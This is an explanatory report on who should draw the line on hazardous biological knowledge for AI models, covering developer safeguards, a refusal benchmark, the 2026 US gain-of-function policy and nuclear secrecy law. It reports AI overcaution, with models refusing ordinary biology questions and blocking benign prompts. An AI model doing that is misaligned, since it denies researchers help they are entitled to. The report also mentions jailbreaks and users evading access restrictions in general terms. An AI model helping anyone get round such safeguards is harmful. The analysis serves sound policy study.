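# Who sets the boundary of hazardous biological knowledge for AI systems

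## What is the boundary, and where does it take effect in an AI system?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include a good deal of biology. Most of that biology is harmless, but a small part could help someone make or spread a dangerous germ or toxin, and the leading companies that build the models try to keep that part from the general public. The hazard boundary is the line between the biological knowledge that an AI system may supply and the knowledge that it should lack, refuse to share, or reserve for approved users. For now, the companies draw most of this line themselves. Governments, biologists and international institutions also have some claim to draw it, and there is little reason to expect them all to put it in the same place.

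### Why there has to be a line

The same biology serves both medicine and weapons. Knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses is usually called "dual-use", and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of that company's models, says that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind the antidote or the vaccine.

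Unlike a textbook, which is also dual-use but freely available, a model answers follow-up questions and tailors its help to the user's particular problem, and it does this for millions of people whom the developer mostly cannot identify. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available resources. Sustained help with a failing experiment might provide a lot of uplift, whereas an alarming fact that anyone can look up provides almost none.

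How much uplift models give in practice is still unsettled. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work with or without models from mid-2025. The trial found no statistically significant uplift overall, but it could have missed a modest effect because so many people in both groups failed to finish. There were also signs that the models helped with individual steps. Models have improved a great deal since. In August 2026 Anthropic said, based on its own assessments, that its model Fable 5 could provide "significant uplift" to a malicious actor.

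Legitimate and harmful requests can be hard to tell apart. For example, a group developing a vaccine might ask a model to help plan a study of whether a virus could change to escape the immunity the vaccine gives (the "vaccine request"). The group has a good reason to ask, because a vaccine that the virus soon evades is of little use. But the same plan could also be useful to someone who wanted a virus to evade vaccines, and the wording of the request may not reveal which of them sent it.

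### From the training data to the user's account

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which leading developers share safety practices, lists more than a dozen technical safeguards in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). The main ones act at five points in a model's lifecycle, and the boundary has to take a different form at each.

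The boundary can first take effect in the training data. A developer can delete hazardous documents before training starts, which requires labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this kind. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test in which experts use harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Any training document with at least two of those terms could then go to a classifier, a separate program trained on 198,184 labelled documents to label text as permitted or hazardous. In the last stage of training, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier as a second check reduced this to 4.96%, so a technical choice nearly halved the amount of text treated as hazardous. The test's writers determined which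 topics the filter covered, a language model selected the key terms, and experts labelled the biology.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times what rival methods withstood, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use hazardous information that a user or a search tool supplied. If the vaccine group attached the relevant papers to its request, a filtered model might well be able to help.

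Some developers of models trained on genetic or protein sequences, rather than prose, have drawn a cruder line by excluding data according to the type of organism. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells), and the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. This kind of rule is easy to apply, but it also removes the viruses that vaccine developers care about. Further training on the missing genomes can also improve some dual-use abilities.

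Developers can also remove knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. The boundary then consists of two collections of data, one for the model to forget and one for it to retain. The Frontier Model Forum warns that modest effort may reverse unlearning and that a model may rebuild the missing knowledge from related facts. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training are consistently enough to defeat existing methods of making a model resist tampering. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

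Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves its underlying knowledge and ability intact. Developers write example requests with the responses they want, or ask people to choose between responses, and some have a second AI system grade responses against written principles. Much of the resulting boundary is implicit in the examples, and nobody can determine exactly where it lies by inspecting the finished model. People can sometimes get round the training with specially written prompts, known as "jailbreaks".

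The fourth point is the conversation itself, where a classifier labels requests or answers and can block them. The classifier needs a written policy with examples, and Anthropic has described how it makes one for Fable 5. The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules that separate safeguarded from allowed content, and asks experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then turns the rules into training data, retrains the classifier and checks that it still flags harmful and dual-use research. Flagged requests go to a less capable model, Opus 5. Virology is among the subjects the classifier flags, so an ordinary Fable user who sent the vaccine request would probably get an answer from Opus 5.

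As a safety margin, Anthropic also blocks some requests that are very likely benign. At launch, the blocked area covered almost all of biology. A rewrite in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a further fall of about 40% in biology blocks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The margin still hinders people with legitimate questions. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher tried a colleague's question about a method for preparing patient samples so that a laboratory can identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered.

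Finally, the boundary can depend on who is asking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run trusted access schemes, which give vetted users biological help withheld from the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The same vaccine request can therefore succeed or fail depending on which account sends it. The developer needs a definition of a legitimate user and a way to check who meets it. That check can admit people using false identities and reject honest outsiders. The US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative raised the question of definition, in connection with training data, in its *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024): "who is considered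 a legitimate user, and who gets to decide?"

The capability threshold sits above all five points. It is a level of model ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer commits to further assessment or stronger safeguards, and applying it requires a test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections as a precaution because the model had done better on the company's weapons-related evaluations. Running a test is easier than saying beforehand what result would cross the threshold. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had expert teams work on several problems, including one with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the next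 biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, agreed with the conclusion but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed it.

### Principle, specification and ruling

Deciding what is too dangerous involves at least three separate decisions. The first is the principle, which defines the harm the boundary should prevent. The second is the specification, which identifies the topics or tasks that fall under the principle. The third is the individual ruling on a particular request from a particular user.

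Developers largely agree on the principle, but their agreement settles little. The Frontier Model Forum limits its taxonomy to severe, large-scale catastrophes such as the creation and use of a bioweapon, and all its member firms have published plans for safeguards against misuse on that scale.

The benchmark that Marshall and colleagues built at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, is an example of a specification. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers. The top tier has 249 prompts on narrow topics that the team wants kept out of training data and that a model should refuse to discuss with general users. The second has 149 prompts on dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss. The third has 144 prompts that are benign, or close to the line but safe, and a model should always answer them. The vaccine request could fall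 into any tier. A general question about how viruses escape immunity looks benign, while practical help with the laboratory work probably belongs in the tier for verified scientists. Assessing an engineered virus's pandemic potential is one of the team's examples for the top tier.

The team then put the prompts to 52 models. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the smallest share of the 398 hazardous prompts, 5.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest, 96.4%. Only 10 prompts were reliably refused by every model. Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to the same industry body, the Forum, but in July 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95.0% of the hazardous prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 52.3%. The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also answered only 76.3% of the prompts that the specialists thought every model should answer, while most models answered more than 98%.

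These scores reflect both specification and ruling, so they are easy to misread. One theme in the top tier, which the team does not name for safety reasons, accounted for more than 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models let through, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. The developers may have considered the theme and left it outside their specifications, or their specifications may cover it and the safeguards fail to recognise it. The first problem would call for an argument about biology and the second for better engineering, but a refusal rate does not show which is needed.

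It is also unclear whether changes after release alter the rules or only how accurately they are applied. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign and near-boundary prompts on October 29, 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while its refusal rate for hazardous prompts barely changed. Anthropic describes its continuing changes as reducing false positives, which suggests that the same rules are being applied more accurately. But the company's August update to Fable 5, which it also described as reducing false positives, involved rewriting the rules.

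Judging people is even harder. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* recounts five cases from a company report of September 2026. All involved working scientists, and one had asked for help with a grant application on the transmissibility and immune evasion of the chikungunya virus, a request similar to the vaccine one. Anthropic said that the users had bypassed its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research, but acknowledged that it could not be certain whether they intended harm. No specification of topics would have settled those cases, because the doubt was about the users.

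### Who could decide, and how to compare them

Four groups could set the boundary. Governments fund and regulate research, keep weapons secrets and increasingly test models. AI companies control the systems and already decide where the boundary falls, and the Frontier Model Forum is their common body. Scientific communities include the biologists who do the work and the biosecurity specialists who study its dangers. International institutions, such as treaty bodies and United Nations agencies, can speak for more than one country. Some of these groups already work together. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company developed its access programme for life scientists in partnership with the US government.

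Six tests help in comparing them, and a candidate may do well on one of the three decisions and badly on another.

1. Expertise. A virologist knows which experiments matter, an intelligence service knows something about who might attempt them, and a developer knows what its classifiers can tell apart. Anthropic claims that providers see threats in real use that governments do not.
2. Legal authority: can the body compel a developer to adopt a boundary, or only recommend one? The Forum describes its own list of safeguards as "not intended to be prescriptive".
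3. Independence from those who gain or lose by the position of the line. A strict boundary costs a company customers. It costs biologists a research tool, so they are not neutral either.
4. Geographic reach. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, so a boundary that binds developers in one country leaves a determined user with somewhere else to go. Reach matters for access as well. In September 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and a vaccine group in another country would have had to wait.
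5. Speed. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, and the behaviour of Opus 5.5 shifted within a week. A committee that meets once a year could fix a principle at that pace, but hardly a classifier's rules.
6. Answerability: to whom does the decision-maker owe an explanation, and can that person check the decision and impose a consequence or a correction? If a model turns the vaccine group away by mistake, the group needs somewhere to appeal. The public has the opposite interest, in finding out when a model has helped someone it should have refused, and no disappointed user will file that complaint.

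## What does US research policy call dangerous biology, and does it bind AI developers?

The US government has published definitions of dangerous biological research since 2012, and the latest, from July 2026, determines which experiments can receive federal money. AI developers don't have to follow it when deciding what a model may explain. But the officials who wrote it faced much the same problem as a company writing rules for a classifier, since they had to describe hazardous work in general terms without covering ordinary medicine. The definition is public, so anyone can see which parts are firm and which depend on judgement.

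### From a list of germs to a list of effects

The 2012 policy covered "dual-use research of concern", meaning life science that somebody could directly misapply to do serious harm. It required review only for projects that involved both one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and one of seven listed experimental effects, such as making a germ spread more easily. A companion policy in 2014 gave duties to universities and other institutions. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* explains that this policy required federally funded scientists who worked with the listed pathogens, such as Ebola and avian influenza, to alert their institutions to potential problems. In 2017 the White House added guidance on proposals to create or use enhanced pathogens capable of starting a pandemic.

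A list of names is easy to check, but in 2023 a scientist quoted by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology complained that such policies tend to consist of "black-and-white lists" while nature works in shades of grey. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had the opposite worry, that the standards for defining a pandemic pathogen were too vague.

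In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) replaced all three documents with a single policy. It required special review for more studies than before, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have covered, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a Science report reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Researchers would flag their own projects, and a review committee at their institution would decide which category, if any, the work belonged to. The government gained no direct power over privately funded research, but institutions that took any federal life-science money were supposed to apply similar oversight to their privately funded scientists, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times.

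This policy hardly had a chance to operate. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Gain-of-function research alters an organism so that it gains or improves an ability, such as infecting another species.

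The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, told scientists to search their own projects for work that met the order's definition. According to a summary by the University of Maine, NIH announced in June that it would terminate support for such work by foreign bodies that were in countries of concern or had inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. A month later ASM (2025), the American microbiologists' society, wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations about dozens of suspended grants, some of them for research it called "long recognized as essential to public health". The replacement policy was due within 120 days but took 441.

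### What the 2026 policy counts as dangerous

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research at home and abroad. A project has to meet two conditions to fall into this category. One concerns the outcome of the experiment. The project must seek, achieve, or carry "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of the following:

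1. making a biological agent's harmful consequences worse, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules);
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other interventions, or helping it evade detection;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
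5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to the agent;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The other condition is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's glossary defines these as substantially negative effects on an important system such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly, and trade losses in a major farm commodity. The effects can also include an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. So a study might count as dangerous partly because of what people could learn from its published results, even if the altered organism never left the laboratory.

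The glossary explains "significant" as "substantially negative", which leaves readers to judge how large the harm must be. "Biological agent" is also broad, covering any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. The 2026 policy is also wider than the order it implements. The order covered experiments that "seek or achieve" an outcome, and the policy adds those with a substantial risk of one. The policy also extends the sixth item, which covered only human populations in the order, to animals and plants.

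The seven outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy, a resemblance the Congressional Research Service noted when the order adopted them. The important change is the removal of the list of pathogens. HHS, the federal health department, describes the new approach as one that looks at the potential consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens". This helps with engineered or newly discovered viruses, which may not be on any list. But a laboratory can no longer get a definite answer by looking up the name of its virus, and must instead judge whether an experiment might have significant societal consequences.

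The category below the banned one is potential DGOF research, which agencies may fund after a review. This is work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could have the same kind of consequences. Under the glossary's definition, experts in the field would have to expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", so an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. An experiment is banned if the risk of a listed outcome is substantial. The policy gives no number for "non-trivial" or "substantial", and two competent virologists could easily disagree about which word fits a particular experiment.

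Reviewers of potential DGOF research have to make sure that the project will not turn into DGOF research, and the applicants must write a plan with whatever changes to the experiment that requires. According to the glossary, this is "not a plan on how to allow for the performance of" either kind of research, so the government has not quite agreed to tolerate potential DGOF research. The glossary's wording is difficult to reconcile with the policy's table, which lists potential DGOF research as permissible after review.

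### Who classifies a project

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, makes the initial classification and must state in writing, before applying for federal money, whether the work meets either definition. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate. If the work might be covered, an institutional committee of at least five people with relevant expertise weighs its risks and benefits with the investigator. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the policy is inconsistent about which institutions need this committee. One passage requires it at institutions with potential DGOF research, while another requires it at every institution that receives federal life-science funding.

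When an agency is considering funding a potential DGOF project, the project then goes to a single "independent third-party review body" for the whole government. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in an emergency or when national security requires it. The funding agency makes the final decision. The body must include specialists in fields such as molecular biology, law enforcement and ethics. It must also name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a yearly account of its recommendations with sensitive details removed.

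It is unclear how independent the committee will be. The funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it, so it is a third party to applicants, but less clearly one to the public. Brenna Doran, a consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026), asked what gap another committee would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table".

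The review body will never see most projects, because their investigators will have declared them not covered. Funding agencies are supposed to check these declarations for mistakes. The review body "may" also audit a random sample of up to 25% of them each year, but the policy sets no minimum, so it could audit none and still comply.

The policy's penalties are heavy compared with its checks. An institution that makes a false declaration can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Grant terms will also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which the government uses to sue people who obtain federal money dishonestly. If ongoing work turns out to look like DGOF research, the investigator must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. These rules will probably lead cautious scientists to declare too much or avoid the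 subject.

### The vaccine request as a grant application

Suppose the group behind the vaccine request applies for a federal grant to study vaccine escape. The second item on the list, on the effectiveness of immunisation, is the most obviously relevant, but whether the study meets it depends on the design. If the group only compares variants that are already circulating, it modifies no virus and is probably outside the definition. If it plans to produce viruses that escape the vaccine, it is seeking a listed outcome, and the definition makes no exception for good motives. Many real designs would fall in between because they might produce such a virus as a by-product. Somebody would then have to decide whether the chance of that was substantial, merely non-trivial, or too small to matter.

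Whether the study meets the condition about society depends much more on the virus. Making a mild, poorly spreading virus resistant to a vaccine might have no serious consequences. But if the vaccine keeps a common infection from filling hospitals, the study comes very close to the government's example. A paper that listed the changes needed to defeat the vaccine might also be an information hazard, and the applicants would have to judge that before they had any results.

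Under a footnote, the benefit of research that will contribute to medical countermeasures "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences". It does not specify how much weight the benefit should get or who makes the final decision. A careful group would probably declare the study as potential DGOF research and wait for the review, and might have to redesign the work so that it never produces a dangerous virus.

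Each of these judgements is based on a full application that names the virus, the laboratory and the people involved. Even so, the same study could be banned, reviewed or ignored.

### Objections and replies

ASM (2026) made this complaint the day after the policy became public. It called the definitions broad, the difference between DGOF and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written", and the penalties high. It predicted that the resulting bans would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a prohibition on useful work. ASM's members do this kind of research, so they could lose from restrictions on it.

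Marc Lipsitch is harder to discount on those grounds because he is an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". In the same article, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, says she thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

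Much of this had already been said about the 2025 order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative welcomed parts of that order, especially its call for stronger screening of synthetic DNA purchases. But the group's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* warned that the order did not define gain-of-function research well, and that a pause could halt large areas of life science. The group asked for clearly defined guidance, which the July 2026 policy was the government's chance to supply. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts had also told *Science* that the order's wording was vague enough to catch useful, low-risk studies. Scientists had disliked the previous system too, and in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) they describe its reviews as slow, opaque and restrictive.

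The administration argues that the policy is clearer than what it replaced. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, an explanatory page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), claims that the policy combines "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". The page also says that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit essential medical products. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

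These statements answer the charge that the government wants to stop vaccine work, but do much less to answer the charge of vagueness. One document has replaced several, and it contains an outright ban, but readers still have to decide what counts as a substantial risk. The administration has left that to guidance from the funding agencies.

It is unclear whether the guidance exists yet. The government gave itself until October 18, 2026 to set up the review body. Funding agencies had until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions, and other officials had until the same date to list foreign entities of concern. NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the affected research as paused in early September, before either deadline. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, summarised the policy in a newsletter dated November 17 and mentioned neither a functioning review body nor any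 guidance. This is weak evidence that they don't exist, because a short summary could leave them out. The agencies may also claim more time, since the policy's opening section allows them 180 days for implementation guidance and a later section allows 120.

A missed deadline would prolong the suspension, which will end only when both the guidance and the review mechanisms are in place, according to NIH's July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Until then, projects that the policy would allow after review cannot be reviewed, and some projects have been waiting since 2025. By January 16, 2027, institutions must set up their own committees and agencies must write the penalties into grants and contracts.

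### Why the policy does not bind AI developers

The policy attaches conditions to federal money. It applies to investigators and institutions that receive federal funds for life-science research, and to the agencies that fund them. Its definition of a research institution includes companies, so an AI company that accepted a federal grant for laboratory biology would have the same duties as a university. Those duties would cover the company's experiments, but there is no sign that they would extend to its model's answers to customers.

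Institutions that do covered research without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though they are warned that not doing so may affect their eligibility for later funding and contracts. An AI company that wants government business might take the warning seriously. But the warning applies only to companies that do covered research, and answering a user's question about an experiment may not count as doing research.

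The government concedes in a footnote that stopping all DGOF research by US entities would require "additional statutory action". The 2025 order had asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, and proposals for any missing legal powers, by November 1, 2025. In July 2026 the government was still promising that a working group would explore the options. Some existing statutes regulate private parties' possession of dangerous agents and their exports, but this policy does not change those statutes.

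Under a separate clause, purely computational research is not prohibited unless it involves an entity of concern, even if it uses software to design new biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the organism in a laboratory and the work meets one of the definitions. For example, the ban would not apply if the vaccine group only asked a model to predict which changes would let the virus escape. If the group then sought a grant to make the predicted virus, it would need to go through the whole classification.

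The policy commits OSTP to convening an interagency group that will "monitor advancements" where AI and biology meet, but gives the group no deadline and no power over developers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the administration chose monitoring over a ban on funding for biological research that uses AI. Some scientists want research policy to go further. In a Nature article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's November 2026 digest, *Our Picks*, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that dual-use research policies should reflect the risks from AI.

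The federal government once wrote a biological definition specifically for AI. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model". A large general-purpose model could qualify if it made it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use biological weapons, even if its developer had added safeguards. Companies had to report to the government on such models, including the results of any tests for help with bioweapons. Until officials worked out detailed criteria, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

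President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came much closer to the question that AI developers face, because it concerned uplift rather than a type of experiment. But it only required companies to report information to the government, and did not specify which requests a model should refuse. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among those who signed an open letter asking Congress for a law requiring screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. The law would apply when someone tries to turn biological knowledge into material, and AI companies would keep their discretion over the knowledge itself.

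### What a developer could borrow

A developer could still adopt parts of the policy voluntarily. The seven outcomes would make a reasonable first draft of a classifier's rules. Because they describe effects, they can cover an unnamed engineered virus that a rule based on types of organism may miss. The category of work that needs review also resembles trusted access and the tier of prompts that Marshall and colleagues reserve for verified scientists.

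The random audit may be the most useful part to copy, because it covers cases that someone has judged to be free of problems, which nobody else has a reason to report. An AI company could similarly have outside experts read a random sample of the biology conversations that its classifier let through. This would raise privacy questions, but it could reveal hazardous answers the classifier missed.

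The definition as a whole would make a poor boundary for a model. Asking why flu vaccines need regular updating touches on the second outcome, and asking how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics touches on the third. A classifier that treated the outcomes as forbidden topics would block much of ordinary medicine. In a grant review, the condition about societal consequences is supposed to exclude such ordinary work. A model that has only one message, from a user it cannot identify, often lacks the facts to apply that condition.

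The definition would also miss some of the worst requests. Six of the seven outcomes involve changing an agent or its hosts, and the seventh involves bringing back an extinct agent, so a request for help producing and releasing an existing pathogen without altering it might not count as gain-of-function research. The policy also doesn't account for uplift, so it treats a technique described in every textbook the same as one known to a few specialists. A developer that copied the exemption for computational work would exempt the tasks its model is best at.

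When the government declines to fund an experiment, it does not forbid anyone to read or write about it, and papers on similar experiments remain available. An AI company that withheld all knowledge related to DGOF research would therefore be going well beyond what the government has decided. If it refused the vaccine request and cited the federal policy as its reason, it would be wrong about the policy, because no official has ruled that the information should be withheld.

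## Can a state restrict biological information as it restricts nuclear secrets?

United States law treats nuclear weapons science as secret. A person who works out how a nuclear weapon functions, even alone and from library books, can commit a crime by explaining it to someone else. No equivalent law exists for biology. Some people who want governments to restrict dangerous AI research have proposed the nuclear law as a model, and Congress could try to write a similar one for pathogens. Its success would depend partly on the Constitution and partly on how closely biological knowledge resembles nuclear knowledge.

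### Secret from birth

According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 uses the term Restricted Data for "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays restricted until officials declassify it or remove it from this category.

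Most government secrets are documents that an official has classified after judging that their release would do harm. Restricted Data needs no such decision, because its subject alone makes it secret, whoever wrote it. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret" or "born classified". *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), in the New York Law Journal, explained that the government doesn't have to show that anybody classified the information or leaked it.

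Nuclear secrecy rules came from the wartime bomb project, where everything was secret from the start. After the war, Congress nearly chose a milder approach. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) recounts that the first Senate bill, in December 1945, separated basic science from technical information. Scientists could have freely shared "all results capable of accomplishment", while the government could have restricted the techniques for achieving them. Revelations of Soviet espionage followed within weeks, and the senators dropped the distinction in favour of Restricted Data. People who write rules for AI models are now attempting a similar distinction, in which the fact that a virus can escape a vaccine would count as a result and the laboratory procedure for making it do so would count as a technique.

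The nuclear law is narrower than the phrase "born secret" suggests. A person commits an offence by communicating Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States or help another country, or with "reason to believe" that somebody will use it for either purpose. Officials told the House committee that no statute punished mere possession. Private citizens who had never had access to secret material also did not have to submit their work for clearance.

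### The Progressive case

In February 1979 The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, sent the Department of Energy a draft article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. The author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer, and the government never claimed that he had seen classified documents. Officials decided that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite the secret parts. When the magazine refused, the government sued.

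In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), a federal trial judge ordered the magazine not to publish the technical passages. This was a prior restraint, an official act that stops speech before it happens, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. Judge Warren believed no court had restrained a publication in this way before. He relied on an exception the Supreme Court had recognised in 1931 for matters such as troop movements in wartime.

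Much of Warren's reasoning would apply to a chatbot. The magazine argued that the information was already public, and the government replied that it could restrict even public information if a writer had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous. Warren found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, but he also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognise what was relevant. A language model supplies that skill to anyone who asks. If Warren was right, the government might be able to restrict an answer that a model assembles from harmless papers, even though each paper is free to read.

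But in 1945 a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had compiled reports on American aircraft production for Germany. He had used magazines, catalogues and conversations, all open to anyone willing "to find, sift and collate" the information.

Warren also set a low bar for what would now count as uplift. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but it was enough for him that the article might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by avoiding approaches that don't work. He thought that wrongly silencing a magazine was bad but reversible, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war.

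Warren's order did not last, because somebody else published similar information in September 1979 and made the case pointless. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records its dismissal on October 1, and the magazine printed the article in November. The House committee called the decision's value as a precedent "unclear", while Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that it continues to provide precedent. The committee's description seems more accurate, because one trial judge's ruling binds no other court and no higher court reviewed this one. Warren found that the statute was neither vague nor too broad, but he never ruled expressly on whether information can be secret from birth.

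He also concluded that he could have granted the order without any statute, because the threatened harm was so grave. If other judges agreed, the government could already ask a court to stop a sufficiently dangerous biology paper, but relying on that would be risky. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Justice White stressed that Congress had not authorised such an order. Justice Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a catastrophe. A biology paper could hardly meet that test, since somebody would still have to read it, decide to attack and succeed in the laboratory.

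### What existing law reaches in biology

President Obama's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009) lets officials classify information on "the development, production, or use of weapons of mass destruction", which include biological weapons, but only if the information is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government. A national laboratory's study of how to turn a virus into a weapon would qualify, but a privately funded university paper on the same subject generally would not. The order forbids officials to classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security", but some basic virology is clearly related and so isn't protected. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new. A government laboratory's list of hazardous topics, drawn entirely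 from public papers, could therefore be secret while a company's identical list was not.

President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985 to settle how the government should treat federally funded fundamental research. The directive, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007), defines such research as basic and applied work "the results of which ordinarily are published". The results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security requires control, the government should classify them. Agencies may not impose lesser restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes". Results from federally funded fundamental research in biology should therefore be either classified or unrestricted, unless Congress has authorized a lesser restriction.

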